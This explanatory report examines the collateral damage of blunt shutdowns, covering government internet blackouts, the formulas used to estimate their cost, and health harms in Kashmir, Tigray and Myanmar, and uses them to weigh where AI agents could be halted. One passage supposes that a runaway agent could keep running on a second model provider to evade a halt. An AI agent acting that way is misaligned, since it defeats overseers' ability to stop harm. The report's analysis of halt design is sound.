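# Collateral damage of blunt shutdowns, from government internet blackouts to a paused agent economy

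## What a blunt shutdown is, and where AI agents could be halted

A blunt shutdown stops everything that passes through a network, a payment system, a cloud or an AI service to stop one thing. The best documented kind is the internet shutdown, in which an authority orders the disruption of internet or phone service for an area or a population. Iran's government ordered one for the whole country on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) reports that the shutdown cut off an estimated 92 million people, most of whom were not protesting.

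The same choice now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and accounts so that it can carry out tasks. Agents buy, sell and contract with each other, with firms and with people, and this trade makes up the agent economy. If some agents start to do damage, for instance by placing thousands of unwanted orders, whoever has to stop them may have no quick way to tell the faulty agents from the rest.

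A blanket halt stops everything passing through a given point, harmful or not, while a targeted halt stops only the accounts, agents or activities that someone has identified as harmful. Either kind needs a halt point, a place where one operator can stop many agents at once. Examples include payment rails, which are systems that move money between accounts, such as card networks; clouds, which rent out computers in their own data centres; and model providers, which run AI models and sell access to them. Collateral damage is the harm a halt does to people and activities that were not its target. Targeted halts can also cause it, because honest customers may be relying on a faulty agent.

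No government or company has yet halted a whole agent economy, so most of the evidence about the collateral damage from a stop at one of these points has to come from older systems. Internet shutdowns are a good place to begin because researchers have counted and measured them for about ten years.

### How a government turns off the internet

*A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, sorts shutdown methods into eight types. Six of them, starting with shutdowns of physical infrastructure, give the general picture.

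The crudest method is to cut the electricity that phone masts run on. During the May 2013 elections in Borneo, Malaysia, people who contacted Access Now's helpline reported that authorities had switched off the masts around key polling stations, apparently to keep election monitors from reporting fraud. In Syria, early in the Arab Spring, the authorities often shut down the grid wherever a street protest took place. This method works at once, needs no cooperation from a phone company and can be limited to one neighbourhood, but it also cuts off street lights and heating.

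A shutdown can also work through routing. The internet consists of separately run networks, and each one announces to the others which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. If a country's networks withdraw their announcements, the rest of the world has no path to them. Gabon lost about three quarters of its address space this way in a 28-hour shutdown during a coup attempt in January 2019. An operator can also leave the announcements in place and set its routers to discard the traffic, which engineers call a null route. Routing changes take time to spread and to undo, and they can leak abroad. When Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube at home in 2008, its altered routes spread across the internet and knocked the site offline worldwide for hours.

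Iran has shut down the internet both by withdrawing some of its route announcements and by blocking traffic while leaving routes announced. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the announced share of the country's address blocks fell from 85.1% to as little as 54.7% in the 2019 shutdown. In 2022 and 2026, the share stayed between 80 and 88% while traffic was blocked, so monitoring only the announcements would have missed these shutdowns. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) also found no matching anomaly in the routing data, even though the number of Iranian machines visible to an internet-wide scanner dropped from about 935,000 to about 19,000 by 24 January.

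The Iranian case is useful here because the loss was spread so evenly across networks. By 16 January the state telecom networks had lost 98.7% of their visible machines, the commercial internet providers 95.5% and the mobile networks 94.4%, although different companies run them. All of them reach the outside world through a gateway run by one company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, which makes that gateway an almost pure example of a halt point.

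Tampering with domain names is a narrower method that blocks only chosen services. Before a phone can open a website, it looks up the site's numerical address on a name server, and a government can make internet providers set their name servers to return a false address. The result is patchy because it depends on every provider cooperating, and users can often get around the block by switching to a foreign name server. China instead forges responses to queries as they cross its networks. Björksten points out that the forgeries also reach foreigners whose queries happen to pass through China.

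Filtering devices sit on the main lines or at each provider, read the labels on the traffic (addresses, domain names, port numbers) and drop whatever matches a rule. Deep packet inspection, a more intrusive method that Björksten lists separately, also examines the contents. Brazil used filters to block the messaging service WhatsApp in December 2015 and twice in 2016. Filter rules can also cover everything, so filters are not inherently precise. In Iran's shutdown of June 2025, the early disruptions affected name servers and the protocols behind private tunnels, and later ones reached the web, email and file transfer, according to the Internet Society's *When networks stay up but services disappear*.

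The last method, throttling, slows traffic until it is useless. Togo's authorities did this after protests in 2025, from nine in the morning until midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September, according to Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance*. Throttling may let an emergency message through. It also lets a government deny that it did anything, because users have trouble telling throttling from a bad connection.

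Björksten treats the location of a shutdown as a separate choice from its method. The options range from a filter at an international gateway, which can isolate a country, to a power switch at a single mast, which can cut off a street. A government with more precise tools may still choose not to use them. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from the outage-monitoring project IODA, records that in 2022 the government cut only mobile networks, only at night, for about two weeks, and left fixed lines running to limit the cost. In January 2026 the same government shut down nearly everything.

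### How often it happens, and why the counts differ

Rosson and Anthonio report that Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The Internet Society, a non-profit that works for an open internet, keeps a separate record. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* puts its total at 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, 70.8% of which lasted a day or less. Access Now's count for 2025 alone is about a third of the Internet Society's seven-year total.

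Much of the gap comes from different counting rules. Access Now in effect counts decisions, treating a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with the same circumstances and perpetrator, as one shutdown. It counts a lasting ban on a messaging app again each year the ban continues. It also includes cuts caused by airstrikes, fuel embargoes, cyberattacks and the disabling of satellite internet. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a blocked service only if the block is national and the service is among the country's ten most popular. It excludes outages caused by malicious activity, though the dataset still includes a 523-day cut in Yemen that began when Houthi forces sabotaged fibre-optic cables.

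Several governments shut off the internet during public exams to prevent cheating. Access Now lists 11 such shutdowns for 2025, while *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society and the Venezuelan digital-rights group Conexion Segura y Libre, lists 59. Access Now records one shutdown per exam period, so its six entries for Iraq cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region. The Internet Society seems to count many such disruptions individually, though its published method does not state a rule.

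Neither total measures how many people lost access or for how many hours, and both depend on what gets recorded. India accounts for 404 of the Internet Society's 916 events, and Access Now attributes its own high Indian count partly to court rulings that require the authorities to publish their orders. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports hundreds to thousands of disruptions in Russia in 2025, but the tracker so far has 17 domestic entries. Sources disagree even about the length of Iran's very prominent January blackout. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre described it in August 2026 as still going on, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured two blackouts, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. Direct measurement deserves more trust here, although IODA notes that Iranians' use of Google services stayed below its earlier level after the January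 reconnection.

Of the national shutdowns, 83.1% lasted a day or less, and the longest up to the end of 2025 ran for 102 days. Blocks still in force on particular services have a median age of more than 900 days. Governments seem able to maintain a narrow block almost indefinitely, while a national shutdown becomes too expensive to keep up. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre similarly say that regional shutdowns last longer because they limit the practical and economic damage.

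### One spare part, and everything it passes through

Suppose a bearing fails on a conveyor in a packaging plant, and the maintenance manager asks an AI agent to find a replacement and have it delivered by Thursday. The agent is a program on a server that the plant rents from a cloud company. The program sends the request to a model provider, together with a list of the tools it may use. The provider's model returns an instruction, such as to search a distributor's catalogue for a certain part number. The program runs the search, sends the result to the model and receives the next instruction.

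After perhaps twenty of these round trips, the program has compared stock at three distributors, checked the bearing's dimensions against the machine's manual, got the manager to approve the price and filled in an order form. Then it pays with a card the plant has set aside for it. The payment request goes from the distributor through the card network to the plant's bank, and the bank's approval comes back the same way.

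This is a dependency chain, a series of services that each need the next one to work. Several of them can also depend on the same company, since the model provider and the distributor's web shop may both rent from the cloud company that hosts the agent.

| Halt point | What a stop does to the order | Who else uses it | The narrowest cut available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The program receives no further instructions | Programmers, help desks, students, other firms' software | One customer account, which may stand for thousands of end users |
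| Cloud | The program itself stops, and perhaps the web shop too | Shops, banks, hospitals and public offices, many with no agents at all | One customer's servers |
| Tools (catalogue, email, order form) | The model still answers, but the program cannot search or order | People who buy from the same site | The agent's login, if the site can tell it from a person's |
| Payment rail | The order goes in, but the money does not move | Everybody who pays by that route, including for groceries | One card or one merchant; all agents only if their payments carry a mark |

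A blanket halt at the payment rail would mostly affect people who have never used an agent. A halt at the model provider would affect only AI traffic, but that includes students translating a paragraph as well as agents making purchases. Judged on collateral damage alone, the model provider looks like the better place for a halt. But halting one provider would not stop agents that run on a competitor's model, or on an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A card network can stop any agent that pays by card, whatever model it uses. Much of the difficulty in choosing a halt point comes from this trade-off between reach and damage to bystanders.

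### How far the comparison with internet shutdowns goes

The largest difference between government shutdowns and a halt of AI agents is motive. Rosson and Anthonio link 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to grave human rights abuses committed at the same time, and Björksten argues that the harm to bystanders often looks intentional. A company or regulator trying to stop faulty agents would have no such purpose and every reason to keep the damage small. Deaths under cover of a blackout are therefore weak evidence about the effects of halting agents. Exam shutdowns are a much closer comparison because the aim is administrative, the authority knows the hours in advance, and everyone else loses service as a side effect. They also show that a shutdown can fail to achieve its aim, since pupils can still cheat with ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces. Large failures at hosting companies are another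 useful comparison because they are unintended and, as the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre observe, their consequences can resemble those of a shutdown.

The legal position differs too. A government usually has to order telecom companies to shut down the internet, and it often doesn't acknowledge the order publicly. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025. A model provider controls its own service and may be able to suspend it under its contracts, with no public order for anyone to challenge in court.

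A government can set the end of an exam shutdown before it starts, but a halt of faulty agents has to last until somebody has found the fault and is satisfied that it is gone, which could take an hour or a month. There have been too few AI halts, including the model suspension of June 2026, to show how long one typically lasts. Data from one-day shutdowns may be the wrong guide.

The damage also depends on what people can use instead. When Brazil blocked WhatsApp, huge numbers of its users moved to Viber and similar services. A national blackout removes those alternatives, and Iran's restricted phone calls as well. A halt at the model provider leaves the web, phones and cards working, so the maintenance manager can order the bearing by hand if someone at the plant still has the login and knows which part to ask for. Blackout figures probably overstate the damage from that kind of halt. They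 would be a better guide to a halt at the payment rail, where neither the agent nor the manager can pay for the bearing unless the distributor accepts another payment method.

Substitutes also help the target evade a shutdown. Users get around filters with VPNs, and a runaway agent's program may have an account with a second model provider and continue running there. Governments tend to respond by blocking several platforms, or all of them. An authority facing agents that switch providers would be under similar pressure to widen the shutdown, and proposals to pause agents in tiers would have to hold up under that pressure.

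## How the economic cost of a shutdown is estimated

Published estimates of the cost of a shutdown come from multiplying national output by the share assumed to be digital, looking for the effect of past shutdowns in national statistics, or adding up the losses that firms and ministries report. The results can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same country. Anyone estimating the cost of halting AI agents will run into the same problems.

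### National output times a digital share

The most widely used formula comes from West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. For a national blackout it runs:

cost = yearly GDP × (days offline ÷ 365) × digital share × (1 + 1.54)

West took the digital economy's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, from Boston Consulting Group projections, which ranged from 1.5% for Indonesia to 12.4% for the United Kingdom. His multiplier comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West writes only "plus the multiplier effect", but his example for the United States shows how he applies it. With 6% of an $18.4 trillion economy counted as digital, a week offline causes a direct loss of about $21 billion. His total is $54.1 billion,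 roughly 2.54 times as much. About 60% of the estimate therefore comes from treating a ratio between jobs as a ratio between dollars.

For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population living in the affected region. For a blocked app, he replaces the digital share with 0.23% of GDP, the amount that free services such as Google, Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp together added to the American economy in 2013. The formula does not account for how many of these services a government blocks, so the estimated cost is the same for a ban on WhatsApp alone as for a ban on all of them. Nationwide app bans made up $1.04 billion of West's $2.4 billion total.

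NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) is an online calculator built on this formula. For sub-Saharan Africa, it uses a model from CIPESA, an African internet-policy organisation. The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017) quotes CIPESA's objection that the earlier models' measures, such as the percentage of businesses with internet access, may be imprecise where much work is informal and people pay by mobile money. NetBlocks calls COST's results "rough estimates". The last update it lists, from November 2021, added 2020 data and began automatically increasing the CIPESA figures by 20% a year.

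Uganda's authorities cut off the internet on 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, and restored it after 101 hours. Simon Migliano of the website Top10VPN, which uses COST, estimated the loss at $3.8 million a day in Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). Multiplying that daily loss by 4.21 days (101 hours) gives a total of $16 million.

Five years earlier, COST estimated the cost of a five-day election shutdown in Uganda at about $9 million (Gray, 2021), or $1.8 million a day. The daily estimate has since doubled, but much of the rise may come from the calculator. An increase of 20% a year over the four years from CIPESA's 2017 framework to the 2021 update would turn $1.8 million into $3.7 million, even if Ugandans used the internet no differently.

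### Searching national statistics for the loss

The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator starts from what happened to GDP in countries that had shutdowns. A plain comparison would mislead because governments often shut down the internet during unrest, and unrest lowers output too. The Internet Society (2025) describes a two-step calculation meant to deal with this. The first step predicts the length of shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. The second relates GDP to the predicted length, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the ratio of dependants to workers. The resulting coefficient goes into a formula:

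cost = coefficient × 100 × daily GDP × days offline × type share

The type share is the fraction of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the worked example, India spends ten days offline in 2021. With a coefficient of 0.0000085, a GDP of $10.2 trillion and a type share of 35%, the loss is $83 million. That is 0.03% of what India produced in those ten days, whereas West's formula, with his 5.6% digital share for India, would give 14%. Oddly, the type share also makes the estimated loss from the same ten days smaller in a year with more app bans.

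*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, using data on 92 countries, and states that its results are correlations, not causal estimates. The two-step approach works only if the factors used to predict shutdowns affect GDP only through shutdowns. That is doubtful for earlier shutdowns, which the current calculator uses as a predictor, because a shutdown that scared off investors last year could still be lowering output this year. When Tagat and colleagues tried two other statistical methods, the estimated effect on GDP stayed negative but was smaller than its standard error. The paper gives the cost of a day offline in India as $67.9 million in the text, but an appendix table gives $8.0 billion for one additional day.

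The cost of a short shutdown is hard to estimate partly because it barely shows up in yearly statistics. Even if India lost 14% of its output for a whole day, its yearly GDP would fall by only 0.04%, far less than it varies for other reasons.

The table sets COST against the Internet Society's estimates. The Pakistani figures come from ITIF's *Disconnected Progress* (2025), the Ugandan NetLoss figure from the Internet Society Uganda Chapter (2026), and the Bangladeshi figures from a June 2026 survey of one-day costs, Al Jazeera's *24 ساعة بلا إنترنت.. كيف يشل انقطاع الشبكة اقتصاد الدول؟*

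| Shutdown | COST | Internet Society | COST is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, one day | $53.2m | $19.1m | 2.8 times |
| India, one day | $1,431m | $67.9m | 21 times |
| Uganda, January 2026, whole shutdown | $16m | $0.57m | 28 times |
| Bangladesh, one day | $78.7m | $0.41m | about 190 times |

The ratio varies too much for any correction factor to reconcile the two methods. The Ugandan gap is wider than it looks because the NetLoss figure is in purchasing-power dollars, which value output at what it buys locally and so make a poor country's economy look larger.

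### Adding up firms' losses in Pakistan

Pakistan also has a count built from business records. Haque and Najib, in *The Economic Cost of Internet Closure*, worked at the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics (PIDE) and put the direct loss at 1.3 billion rupees a day, about $4.5 million. They added up five items:

- telecom companies' lost revenue, 450 million rupees
- freelancers' lost orders, 390 million
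- card payments that did not go through, 325 million
- food delivery, 135 million
- ride-hailing, about 30 million

COST's $53.2 million is nearly twelve times PIDE's estimate, mostly because it covers more. PIDE counted only the closure of 3G and 4G mobile data and left out indirect losses, while COST estimates the cost of a complete blackout and builds on a formula with a multiplier for indirect losses. If COST applies the multiplier as West did, about $21 million of its figure is direct loss. The remaining gap between that and PIDE's figure would have to come from fixed lines and digital business outside PIDE's five items, unless COST's digital share is too high.

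Dates seem to matter less. The Express Tribune's *Internet closures cost Pakistan Rs1.3bn in just 24 hours* reported the PIDE estimate in October 2023. ITIF quoted COST's figure in January 2025, and Al Jazeera's survey gave the same figure 17 months later, which suggests that nobody had updated the inputs.

However, the true cost could be lower than the PIDE figure. For freelancers, Haque and Najib counted the industry's entire average daily revenue, which assumes that nobody had a fixed line or could deliver the work a day late. For card payments, they counted the full value of the missing purchases, although some of those customers presumably paid cash instead. They could also have counted a takeaway meal twice if it would have been ordered through an app and paid for by card.

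Still, the card data are the best evidence in any of these estimates, because they record actual spending on both ordinary days and days offline, which a model can't do. On one payment network, the daily value of card purchases fell from 606 million to 330 million rupees. PIDE's total equals 0.57% of Pakistan's daily GDP, about 19 times the share that the NetLoss example implies for a complete blackout in India, so the two methods are unlikely to agree.

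### Why the figures for Iran seem to agree

Several estimates of the daily cost of a shutdown in Iran in 2026 fall between $30 million and $41 million. COST gives $37.4 million. In January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the loss at 5,000 billion tomans, which ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) converts to $38 million at the official exchange rate and $32 million at the free-market rate. In April Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated $30 million to $40 million. The fact-checking outlet Factnameh, whose calculation ASL19 publishes, took 4% of a daily GDP of $1,016 million and got $40.6 million.

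Hashemi's figure includes side effects, while Kolahi's covers only direct losses. Hashemi put the loss to the core of the digital economy at only a tenth of his figure, or $3 to 4 million. Kolahi put the total with indirect losses at up to $80 million, as bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026) reported. Estimates of the total loss therefore range from $32 million to $80 million a day. The ministry has not explained its calculation and Kolahi cited unnamed estimates, so both may be based on the same kind of GDP share that Factnameh used.

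Flat rates per head are no more reliable. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* gives daily losses per 10 million people of $23.6 million for countries with high connectivity, $6.6 million for medium and $0.6 million for low. For Iran's 92 million people, that means $217 million, $61 million or $6 million, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the category chosen.

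These daily rates are also easy to multiply by the number of days. The two blackouts that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured lasted about 103 days in total, which comes to $3.9 billion at COST's rate. That sum assumes the same loss every day. Kolahi warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, and when a business closes for good, its income is still lost after the connection returns.

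### The global total

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives the best-known worldwide figure. Top10VPN reviews tools for getting around internet blocks and openly opposes shutdowns. It applied COST to 212 shutdowns in 28 countries and estimated a total cost of $19.7 billion, up 156% from $7.69 billion in 2024.

Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of that total, up from $16.6 million the year before, according to the Russian outlet Holod. The total outside Russia rose only slightly, from about $7.7 billion to $7.8 billion. Njoya (2026) reports in *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025* that the cost in sub-Saharan Africa fell from $1.56 billion to $1.11 billion.

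Top10VPN counts 37,166 hours of disruption in Russia in a year, which has only 8,760 hours, because it adds up disruptions in different regions and networks even when they overlap. This inflates the hours much more than the estimated cost, because Top10VPN scales a regional shutdown by the region's share of national output, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Internet Shutdowns Cost Pakistan US$1.62 Billion*. At COST's rate for all of Russia, $404.7 million a day, a nationwide shutdown of 37,166 hours would have cost more than $600 billion. Top10VPN's published estimate is $11.9 billion, equivalent to about 29 days of nationwide shutdown.

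Some losses are probably still counted twice. Top10VPN counts a mobile blackout and a simultaneous social media block on fixed lines as separate losses, although a shop affected by both can lose the same sale only once. Another $3.73 billion of the Russian total is for throttling that let only about the first 16 kilobytes load from many Western-hosted websites. Top10VPN calls that figure a "high-level approximation".

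### What the figures leave out or count twice

West's formula counts every digital sale blocked by a shutdown as lost, even if the customer makes the purchase the next morning. NetLoss handles delayed purchases better in principle, because a purchase postponed by a week still appears in the same year's GDP. That may be one reason its figures are lower.

Estimates also account for substitutes only roughly. Top10VPN stops counting a social media ban after 365 days, on the assumption that users have by then moved to other platforms, but many move in the first week. This matters a great deal for Pakistan, where social media bans, especially the one on X, account for 84% of the $1.62 billion in losses that Top10VPN estimated for 2024.

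Informal work can make these estimates too low. CIPIT's *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2023) cites an estimate that 37.65% of economic activity in 49 African countries goes unrecorded, so a formula that starts from official GDP leaves it out. Estimates based on the digital share of the economy can also miss businesses that look offline. allAfrica's *Internet Has Been Restored in Uganda* describes small firms that operate through WhatsApp and take payments by mobile money. CIPESA's *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Ugandas Digital Economy* reports that one Ugandan mobile-money service handles about $144 million a day. Those payments are turnover and don't measure lost output, but they show that a count of online companies would overlook many people.

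Lost investment may outlast the other losses, but the evidence on it is thin. According to Business Recorder's *The Cost of Internet Shutdown* (2023), some players may have exaggerated Pakistan's short-term losses, and damaged investor confidence was the bigger issue. Tagat and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant effect on foreign investment. The calculators do not include the cost of harm to health.

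Some losses during a shutdown have a different cause. When Pakistan closed its mobile internet, protests were also blocking roads, and intercity bus companies lost 400 to 500 million rupees a day. PIDE listed these losses separately. Comparing total output on those days with output on normal days would have counted them as a cost of the shutdown.

Better data could come from satellites or from firms. Tagat and colleagues suggest using the brightness of lights at night to estimate local economic activity, but they warn that fires and natural disasters distort this measure and that figures such as inflation are not published often enough to match it. They also cite a World Bank survey in Myanmar, in which over a third of companies said limited internet access had severely constrained their operations. Such a survey shows how widespread the problem was but does not give the loss in dollars.

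### What an estimate for AI agents would need

One could easily adapt the Brookings formula to agents by replacing the digital share with the share of business that agents handle. The adapted formula would repeat the same errors, which could be very large for short halts.

Suppose a parts distributor receives $10,000 of orders an hour from AI agents, and a model provider halts the agents for four hours. Measured by turnover, the loss is $40,000. But the distributor's records show that 70% of the missing orders arrived later the same day, customers' staff placed another 20% by hand, and 10% never came, so it lost $4,000 in sales. If it keeps a quarter of each sale after paying its suppliers, it lost $1,000. The economy as a whole may have lost nothing if a competitor made those sales.

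The customer can lose much more than the distributor. If the plant with the broken conveyor misses the cut-off for Thursday delivery, it may lose a day's production because it lacks one bearing, while the distributor's sales records would show only a small order that came in late.

An estimate would therefore require hourly records of orders, payments and completed tasks from before, during and after a halt, with each labeled as agents' or people's work. It would also require data on which customers can still do the work by hand, how long they can keep that up and what the extra hours cost them. Losses would need to be measured for halts of different lengths, since a daily rate doesn't account for deadlines such as the plant's.

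Accidental outages at model providers are probably the best place to collect these data. Tagat and colleagues similarly argue that the losses caused by an internet outage are easier to identify when it results from a storm or cut cable, because nobody ordered it in response to a political crisis. The provider's request logs would show when agents stopped and resumed, and sales and production records would show how much of the missing work customers later made up.

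## Harm to health, emergency help and livelihoods in long shutdowns

The cost formulas do not count harm such as a late ambulance or a missed course of drugs. This harm should be worst in long shutdowns, and Indian-administered Kashmir, Ethiopia's Tigray region and Myanmar have all had shutdowns lasting months or years. But each coincided with a curfew, a war or a coup, which also kept people away from hospitals and work. A 14-hour failure at the Australian phone company Optus in September 2025 was far smaller, but it did not happen during a conflict, so the effect of the lost calls is easier to isolate.

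### Kashmir: a curfew and a cut at once

On 5 August 2019 the Indian government ended Kashmir's autonomy, imposed a curfew and cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet. Phone service came back in stages over the following months. Mobile data returned in January 2020, after a Supreme Court ruling, but only at 2G speed and at first only for approved sites. Full-speed mobile data returned in February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began.

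Access Now counts throttling to 2G speed or below as a form of blackout, as its researcher Zach Rosson explains in Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026). A doctor with a 2G connection can still send a typed question to a specialist. But sending a 10-megabyte scan at 100 kilobits a second, a plausible 2G rate, takes more than 13 minutes, if the connection holds that long.

The best-known estimate of the economic harm comes from the Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association. In December 2019 it estimated that the first four months had caused losses of about 179 billion rupees (roughly $2.5 billion) and eliminated nearly half a million jobs. These figures include losses from all causes during those months. For example, the government had told tourists to leave a few days before phone service stopped, so hotels would have lost those guests even if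 the phones had kept working.

Hospital figures from Kashmir would have the same flaw, and two studies from elsewhere in India suggest how serious it could be. *The Impact of General Strike on Government Healthcare Delivery in Kerala State* used patient counts obtained from government health centres through freedom-of-information requests. Outpatient visits fell significantly on strike days and did not rise the day after to make up for it. Patients seem to have skipped those visits altogether, unless they went to private clinics, which provide much of Kerala's care and were not in the data. Emergency visits fell at all seven centres that supplied figures, although only one of the falls was statistically significant. If strikes made no difference, the chance of all seven falling would be about 1 in 128.

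The other study concerns India's COVID-19 lockdown, which began on 24 March 2020 with four hours' notice. Although critical health services were officially exempt, medical services under government health insurance fell by 51% across the country, according to *The effects of India's COVID-19 lockdown on critical non-COVID health care*. The press reported that curfews kept patients and staff at home and that hospitals turned people away. Phones still worked in India as a whole. A strict curfew can therefore sharply reduce medical care without a communications shutdown, so a similar fall in Kashmir in 2019 would be weak evidence that the loss of phone service caused harm.

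That lockdown also reached Kashmir while its mobile data was still slow, which adds a third cause from March 2020 on. *Themes Surrounding COVID-19 and Its Infodemic* analyses posts from an international health forum, whose members named shutdowns and slow connections in conflict-prone places as obstacles to the COVID-19 response. The posts are informed opinion, and nobody can use them to count delayed treatments.

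### Tigray: phones, power, banks and roads

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government and its Eritrean allies fought a war against Tigray's regional forces. Telecommunications, electricity, banking and transport stopped for the first two months, according to *War related disruption of clinical tuberculosis services in Tigray, Ethiopia*. Limited service then returned in many areas. In June 2021 the Tigrayan forces retook the regional capital, Mekelle, and the federal government put the region under siege.

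The most obvious way a shutdown can harm people is by stopping them from calling an ambulance. *Damage to the public health system caused by war-related looting or vandalism* reports that Tigray had 250 ambulances before the war, or about one for every 23,000 people on the paper's population estimate. But ambulances had to stop work in the first two months of the war, so people could not have got one even with a working phone.

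A hospital without phones or email can't order drugs, but in besieged Tigray an order would have achieved little. Almost no medical supplies reached the region apart from small amounts of medication from international donors, according to *Vicarious trauma on the hemodialysis healthcare workers*. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, also needs large amounts of power and water, and the war and siege put both at risk.

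The loss of contact between clinics probably did further harm. In the tuberculosis study, a nurse at a small hospital that soldiers had used as a camp said that five of their ten patients came back once things had calmed down somewhat. The nurse told them to go to Mekelle, 72 kilometres away. An internist at Ayder, the region's largest hospital, described many patients from rural areas asking for tuberculosis drugs without documents or a referral. Treatment takes months, and a doctor who takes over halfway needs to know which drugs the patient has had and for how long. A phone call to the home clinic could have answered this if the clinic still had its staff and records.

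Unpaid wages are the clearest example of harm through a halt point. In *Lived experience of healthcare providers amidst war and siege*, staff at Ayder said they had gone nine months without pay or access to a bank, while the blockade pushed up the cost of living. They worried about finding food for themselves and their families. Relatives elsewhere could not have sent them money through a bank account either. Reopening the banks would have restored the wages only if whoever funded the hospital was still sending money.

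None of the large figures from Tigray isolates the effect of the telecoms cut. *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters* reports that 87% of the 106 health facilities assessed between mid-December 2020 and early March 2021 were not working or only partly working. The dialysis paper reports that more than 70% of facilities were looted or deliberately vandalised during the active fighting. If the two counts cover similar facilities, looting and vandalism alone could explain most of the 87%.

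*Perilous medicine in Tigray*, a systematic review, shows how rarely anyone observed the telecoms cut by itself. Of the documents it covers, 28 (about 70%) report interrupted health services. The review cites seven documents for the loss of telecommunications, and six of those seven also for a loss of fuel or banking. Comparing the months before and after reconnection would do little to isolate the effect of the telecoms cut, because telecommunications, banking and transport began to return at about the same time.

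*War and Health Care Services Utilization for Chronic Diseases* warns that hundreds of patients with tuberculosis or HIV went untreated for months and risk developing drug-resistant disease. Its limitations section states that the study's design cannot determine causality, so the study cannot establish that the war as a whole caused these harms, still less that any one part of it did.

### Myanmar: repeated shutdowns under a military government

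Myanmar's government cut mobile internet in parts of Rakhine State in June 2019, during fighting there. After the military coup of February 2021, shutdowns spread to the whole country. Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns In 2021 Report* (2022) gives Access Now's count of at least 15 shutdowns that year. Unlike Tigray, which lost most of its connections at once, Myanmar has had a long series of cuts, alongside fighting and military control of the networks.

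The share of children in Myanmar who received their third dose of diphtheria vaccine fell from 84% in 2020 to 37% in 2021, the year of the coup, but causes other than the shutdown could explain the fall. *Struggling to resume childhood vaccination during war in Myanmar* attributes it to the collapse of the vaccination programme after the military imprisoned its director, other staff fled, and medical workers at all levels left their government jobs in protest. The junta also blocked shipments of vaccines. *The Myanmar military coup* adds that the authorities arrested at least 85 doctors and that soldiers were present in many hospitals, which probably frightened patients away. Any of these could have cut vaccination sharply even if every phone in the country had been working.

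Individual testimony can be more informative here than national statistics, because a witness can describe the point at which the missing connection mattered. TechRadar's *The Sound of the Silenced* mentions an activist in Myanmar who had to ride a motorbike to find a signal and call for help during an airstrike. The airstrike caused the injuries and destruction, but the missing signal delayed the call by the length of the ride and would also have stopped a warning from coming in. The story is one of eight first-hand accounts that Access Now published for a campaign, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

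During a shutdown, a hospital may also be unable to contact its own doctors in an emergency, according to a 2022 report by the UN human rights office, summarised in allAfrica's *UN Warns of Rising Internet Shutdowns As Digital Blackouts Spread Worldwide* (2026). This is easy to believe, and unlike the case of the ambulances in Tigray, it could happen without a war. Measuring the effect would require hospital records of when staff tried to reach a doctor and when the doctor arrived, comparing days with and without a connection under the same curfew.

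### Optus: emergency calls fail in peacetime

Optus and its contractor Nokia began a network upgrade shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025. An independent review, which Optus commissioned from business executive Kerry Schott, found that Optus had given Nokia the wrong instructions and that Nokia had chosen a wrong method, which shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls (RNZ, 2025). Ordinary voice calls still went through by another path, but calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, did not. Over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, according to James in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*.

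*‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (Michael West Media, 2025) reports that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to realise there was a problem, despite early alerts. Telstra, the rival company that answers all Triple Zero calls and passes them on to police, fire and ambulance services, didn't notice either. *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* (iTnews) quotes its statement to a Senate inquiry that its systems showed no missed or failed calls. The calls never reached Telstra, so it could have seen only a dip in volume. It answered 11.7 million calls in 2025, or about 19,000 in an average 14 hours, and the missing calls were little more than 2% of that.

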